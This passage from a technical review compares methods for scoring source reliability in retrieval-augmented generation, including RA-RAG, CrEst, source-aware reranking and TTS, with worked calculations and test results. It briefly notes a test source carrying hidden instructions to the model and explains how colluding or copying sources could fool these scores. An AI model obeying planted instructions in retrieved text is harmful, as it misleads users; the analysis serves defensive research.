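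Adding S4 and S5 reverses the result. UWisc now beats MSR for Dewitt by three votes to two, UW beats Google by the same margin, and BEA wins the vote for Carey outright. S3 and S4 agree with all five results, S5 with four, S1 with two and S2 with one. The new weights are 4 for S3 and S4, 3 for S5, 1 for S1 and 0 for S2. In the second vote UWisc leads MSR by 11 to 1, so further rounds won't correct the error. The algorithm gets three of the five answers wrong and rates S3 at 100% and S1 at 40%, when the true figures are the reverse.

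The two copies added no evidence, but the algorithm counted them as independent. Dong and colleagues therefore detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. A question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources often agree on the right answer but rarely on the same wrong one. If independent answers are wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its entries, their formulas give a likelihood ratio in favour of copying of 1.2 for a shared right answer, about 400 for a shared wrong answer, and 0.2 for a disagreement. S3 and S4 share two right answers and three wrong ones, for a combined ratio of about 92 million. S1 and S2 share three right answers and disagree twice, for a combined ratio of 0.07.

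That calculation uses the right answers, which the software doesn't have. If the software took the first vote among all five sources as correct, S1 and S2 would seem to share two mistakes, which would make them look like the ones copying. So the method alternates between re-estimating the copying and re-estimating the answers, over several rounds.

In a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers, weighting sources by accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a plain vote. But accuracy weighting helped on real author lists from 877 online bookstores. A plain vote was right for 71 of 100 books, accuracy weights alone for 79, copy detection alone for 83, and the two together for 87.

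Copy detection is harder to fool, but it can still be fooled. In a simulation with 25 other sources, 1,000 falsifiers that simply copied one another couldn't get a single false value accepted. But four falsifiers could get one accepted if the first was right about everything else and the other three copied about 80% of its entries and filled in the rest at random.

### Applying the vote to retrieved documents

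*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) seems to have been the first paper to apply this algorithm to RAG. Its system, RA-RAG, searches each source separately and has the model answer from that source alone. A second program replaces any answer that the retrieved text doesn't support with "I don't know", and a third groups answers that mean the same thing. The system runs the voting rounds in advance on a set of test questions (200 in the main experiments) and stores the weights.

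When a user asks a question, RA-RAG consults the sources from most to least reliable, stops once four have given an answer, and takes a vote weighted by their estimated reliability. In one example, two of six sources dated the return of a television series to November 2018, one dated it to November 2017, and three gave no answer. An unweighted vote would pick 2018. RA-RAG had estimated the first two sources' reliability at 26% and 32% and the third's at 89%, which gave them weights of 0.6, 0.9 and 4.3, so it correctly chose 2017.

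With 1,000 sources, stopping after four answers instead of asking every source reduced the model calls per question from 1,000 to about 9, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Using the four most reliable sources, whether or not they covered the question, gave 68.9%. However, each simulated source had relevant documents for 60% of the questions. If each covered 1%, as a specialised website might, finding four answers would take about 400 calls.

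In a harsher test, each of nine sources was right either 90% or 10% of the time. The plain vote got much worse once more than four sources were unreliable. RA-RAG held up much better, presumably because the unreliable sources often gave different wrong answers. If most of the nine had given the same wrong answers, RA-RAG would have given those sources high weights, as it did with S3 and its copies.

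Hwang and colleagues also tested RA-RAG's reliability estimates on real people, checking their claims through Google News. For one politician, RA-RAG estimated that 17.5% of the claims were true, against 16.5% according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact. For another, the figures were 53.9% and 60.6%. This agreement may overstate RA-RAG's accuracy, because the news search may well have returned articles about PolitiFact's own verdicts. A breaking-news account on X was harder to assess. RA-RAG judged 79.5% of its posts correctly, while calling every post true would have scored 73.8%.

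RA-RAG's weights stay fixed until someone runs the estimation again, so a hacked account would keep its good score in the meantime. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, update the scores after every question instead. All sources start equal. When users report that an answer was right, the sources that contributed to it gain points, and when it was wrong they lose points. The system then ranks each document by

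(1 − α) × relevance + α × source reliability

where α sets how much the source matters.

The researchers tested this with six sources whose corruption ranged from 0% to 100%. When all six held the same documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered 37.4% of questions correctly without the scores, 46.6% with them, and 49.0% when nothing was corrupted. When each source held different documents, the scores raised accuracy only from 34.4% to 37.4%. The best source often had no documents relevant to the question, and its high score pushed irrelevant ones up the ranking.

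The blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can alter, protects the scores from tampering after they are recorded. It checks that each update belongs to a genuine question, but not that the user's feedback is honest.

### Scoring without a track record

*CrEst* needs no history, because it scores each document only against the others retrieved for the same question. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. The method imagines an ideal true document somewhere among them and gives a higher score to documents nearer to it:

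score of document i = 1 / dᵢ

where dᵢ is the expected squared distance from document i to the ideal one. Nobody can measure that distance directly, but under the method's assumptions the squared distance between any two documents is the sum of their distances to the ideal one. Three documents therefore give three equations, and the solution for the first is

d₁ = (δ₁₂ + δ₁₃ − δ₂₃) / 2

where δ is the squared distance between a pair. If δ₁₂ = 4, δ₁₃ = 10 and δ₂₃ = 12, then the three distances are 1, 3 and 9, and the scores are 1, 0.33 and 0.11.

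The version for closed models, which only accept prompts, calculates a set of scores with each of several embedding models. It prompts the language model once with each set of scores and keeps the answer most similar to the others. The version for open models averages the scores and uses them to scale the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each piece of text influences the output.

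On one set of questions, Mistral 7B scored 59.7% without CrEst, 64.3% with the closed version and 61.4% with the open one. Combining the open version with InstructRAG, a method that has the model reason about each document first, raised the score to 80.9%. But the same combination lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy on another set from 48.8% to 31.4%.

The embedding distances CrEst uses can't fully measure credibility. For example, "The skin test was positive" and "the skin test was negative" are nearly the same sentence, and many embedding models would place them close together. The paper shows that documents containing the right answer score higher than distractors, but that could be mostly relevance. CrEst did keep an advantage when the researchers swapped right answers for wrong ones in some documents. According to the paper, it can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable.

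A simpler option is to decide in advance how much each type of source deserves. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, rank documents by

score = similarity to the question × λ(source type)

The reliability weight λ is set by judgement at 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A source's score is its similarity multiplied by λ, so a blog post with a similarity of 0.90 scores 0.45 and a peer-reviewed article with a similarity of only 0.60 ranks above it at 0.57.

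In a test of this method on 120 health documents and ten questions, the share of the top five results that were relevant rose from 48% to 72%. Relevance meant only that a document was on topic, and λ contains no information about topic, so the relevant documents must have tended to come from the favoured types of source. That might not be true of another collection.

Reranking had a much smaller effect on false documents. The researchers had planted ten misleading ones, which took up 16 of the 50 top-five places (32%) across the ten questions before reranking and 14 (28%) after it. The results got worse for two questions.

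Even this result assumes that each planted document is honestly labelled, as either "AI-generated" or "user-generated". Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that an attacker who labelled a false page as peer-reviewed would escape the penalty. The method therefore suits a hospital's records better than the open web, as do the credibility labels in Pan and colleagues' training.

### Agreement beyond chance

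Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, consider what happens when website owners want to appear in AI summaries and write their pages accordingly. Their system, Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), is meant to make accurate reporting the best way to be included:

1. It splits the sources into two random groups and has a model summarise each group.
2. It breaks each summary into separate claims and checks whether every source in the other group supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each one. A source therefore can't choose the claims that determine its score.
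3. It scores the sources on how well they agree with one another, drops those below a threshold, and writes the final summary from the rest.

The score for a pair of sources is

agreement on the same claim − agreement on two different claims

averaged over the claims. The subtraction removes agreement that would occur anyway. Suppose half the claims are true, and two independent sources each judge 90% of them correctly. They agree on the same claim 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and match on different claims 50% of the time, so their score is 0.32. Two sources that contradict everything agree 100% of the time in both cases and score 0.

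The researchers tested TTS with seven sources per question. Four were good, one was correct but very short, and two gave a wrong answer, one of which also contained hidden instructions to the model. On the ClashEval questions, an ordinary summary contained the right answer 15.6% of the time. Keeping only the claims that most sources supported raised this to 38.4%, and TTS raised it to 77.1%. However, the four good sources were paraphrases of one reference answer, so they agreed more than independently written sources would.

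TTS also gave scores near zero to a bloc of four sources that contradicted every claim, while a majority-based score rewarded them. This is the easiest kind of collusion to detect with this formula. If the four instead shared a made-up story that supported half the claims and contradicted the other half, regardless of the truth, they would score 0.5 with each other and 0 with honest sources. In a pool with four honest sources like those above, each colluder would average 0.21 and each honest source 0.14. The theory rules this out by assuming that sources err independently given the truth, an assumption that copying breaks.

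### Filtering, ranking or telling the model

In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), Ge, Wu and colleagues compared ways for software to use source scores. They used CONFACT, a set of real claims for which a Google search had returned both supporting and contradicting pages. For example, Iran's Mehr News Agency reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had quit the French team over remarks by President Macron, while the BBC reported that Pogba had called the claim fake.

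The researchers took their information about each outlet from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. They used it to remove pages from unreliable outlets, to rank passages, or to put a description of the outlet beside each passage the model read.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because 486 of the 611 claims were false. Always answering "No" would be right 79.5% of the time, and almost none of the methods beat that by even one percentage point. Majority voting reached 79.5% to 79.9%, apparently by answering "No" nearly every time. Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "Yes" and "No", is more useful because always answering "No" scores only 44.

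| Method | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no background | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Unreliable outlets removed | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Outlet's score added to the ranking | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Direct answer, background beside each passage | 68.0 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning first, no background | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| Reasoning first, background beside each passage | 68.3 | 73.9 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that background on the outlets significantly improves fact-checking when the model sees it while answering. When the type of prompt was kept the same, however, the gain was at most about two and a half points. With reasoning, Llama gained nothing and a third model, Qwen-2, gained less than a point. Their finding that ranking by credibility did harm is firmer. As in Lu and colleagues' test, the reason is that a reliable outlet may not have the relevant passage.

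Automatically generating descriptions for outlets the website doesn't cover brought no clear benefit. People aren't an easy replacement for the website either, because the annotators gave a trustworthy rating to 69.8% of the misleading outlets that the website had flagged as unreliable.

### Costs, lone sources and newcomers

Methods for estimating reliability differ most in what they need beforehand and in how they treat a source that is right when the others are wrong.

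| Method | Needed beforehand | A lone correct source | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RAG | Voting rounds on test questions | Can win if it has earned enough weight | About 7 to 9 model calls in the tests with 10 or more sources |
| CrEst | Nothing | Scores low | Embeddings, plus several prompts for closed models |
| Source-aware reranking | Honest labels and a λ for each type | Can win if its type has a high λ | One multiplication per document |
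| TTS | Nothing | Scores low | About 174,000 tokens of input, or $0.07 |

RA-RAG's calls cost less than a tenth of a cent per question with GPT-4o-mini, so TTS cost roughly 80 times as much, although the two used different models. Neither includes copy detection like that of Dong and colleagues, which can make finding the truth 10 to 100 times slower, as Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection*. Copy detection still seems worth trying, because this method compares answers instead of wording and so could catch a reworded copy. RA-RAG already collects every source's answers to the same questions.

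If three copied entries in a chart list a penicillin allergy and only the clinic's letter rules it out, any method based on agreement will score the letter lowest. A high fixed λ for test results would prevent this, but someone would have to decide in advance that tests deserve more trust.

Any method that scores sources on their history has trouble with new ones. In Lu and colleagues' system, the best source supplied about 40% of the documents at first and more than 80% later, which leaves new sources few chances to earn points. RA-RAG can instead overrate a new source, because one that has answered only two test questions and agreed both times gets a perfect score. One remedy is to start each source at the typical agreement rate for its type and count that rate as some number of earlier answers. If the typical rate is 60% and counts as ten answers, a source that agrees two times out of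 two scores (6 + 2) / (10 + 2), or 67%, instead of 100%.

None of these methods keeps a separate score for each topic. A clinic that is right about 95% of blood pressures and 50% of allergies would score 72.5% on an equal mix of the two, which is wrong for both. Separate scores would fix this but need far more data. For a source that is right 80% of the time, 200 test questions give an estimate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Splitting those questions evenly over 20 topics leaves ten per topic and a standard error of about 13 points, which is too large to tell a good source from a mediocre one.
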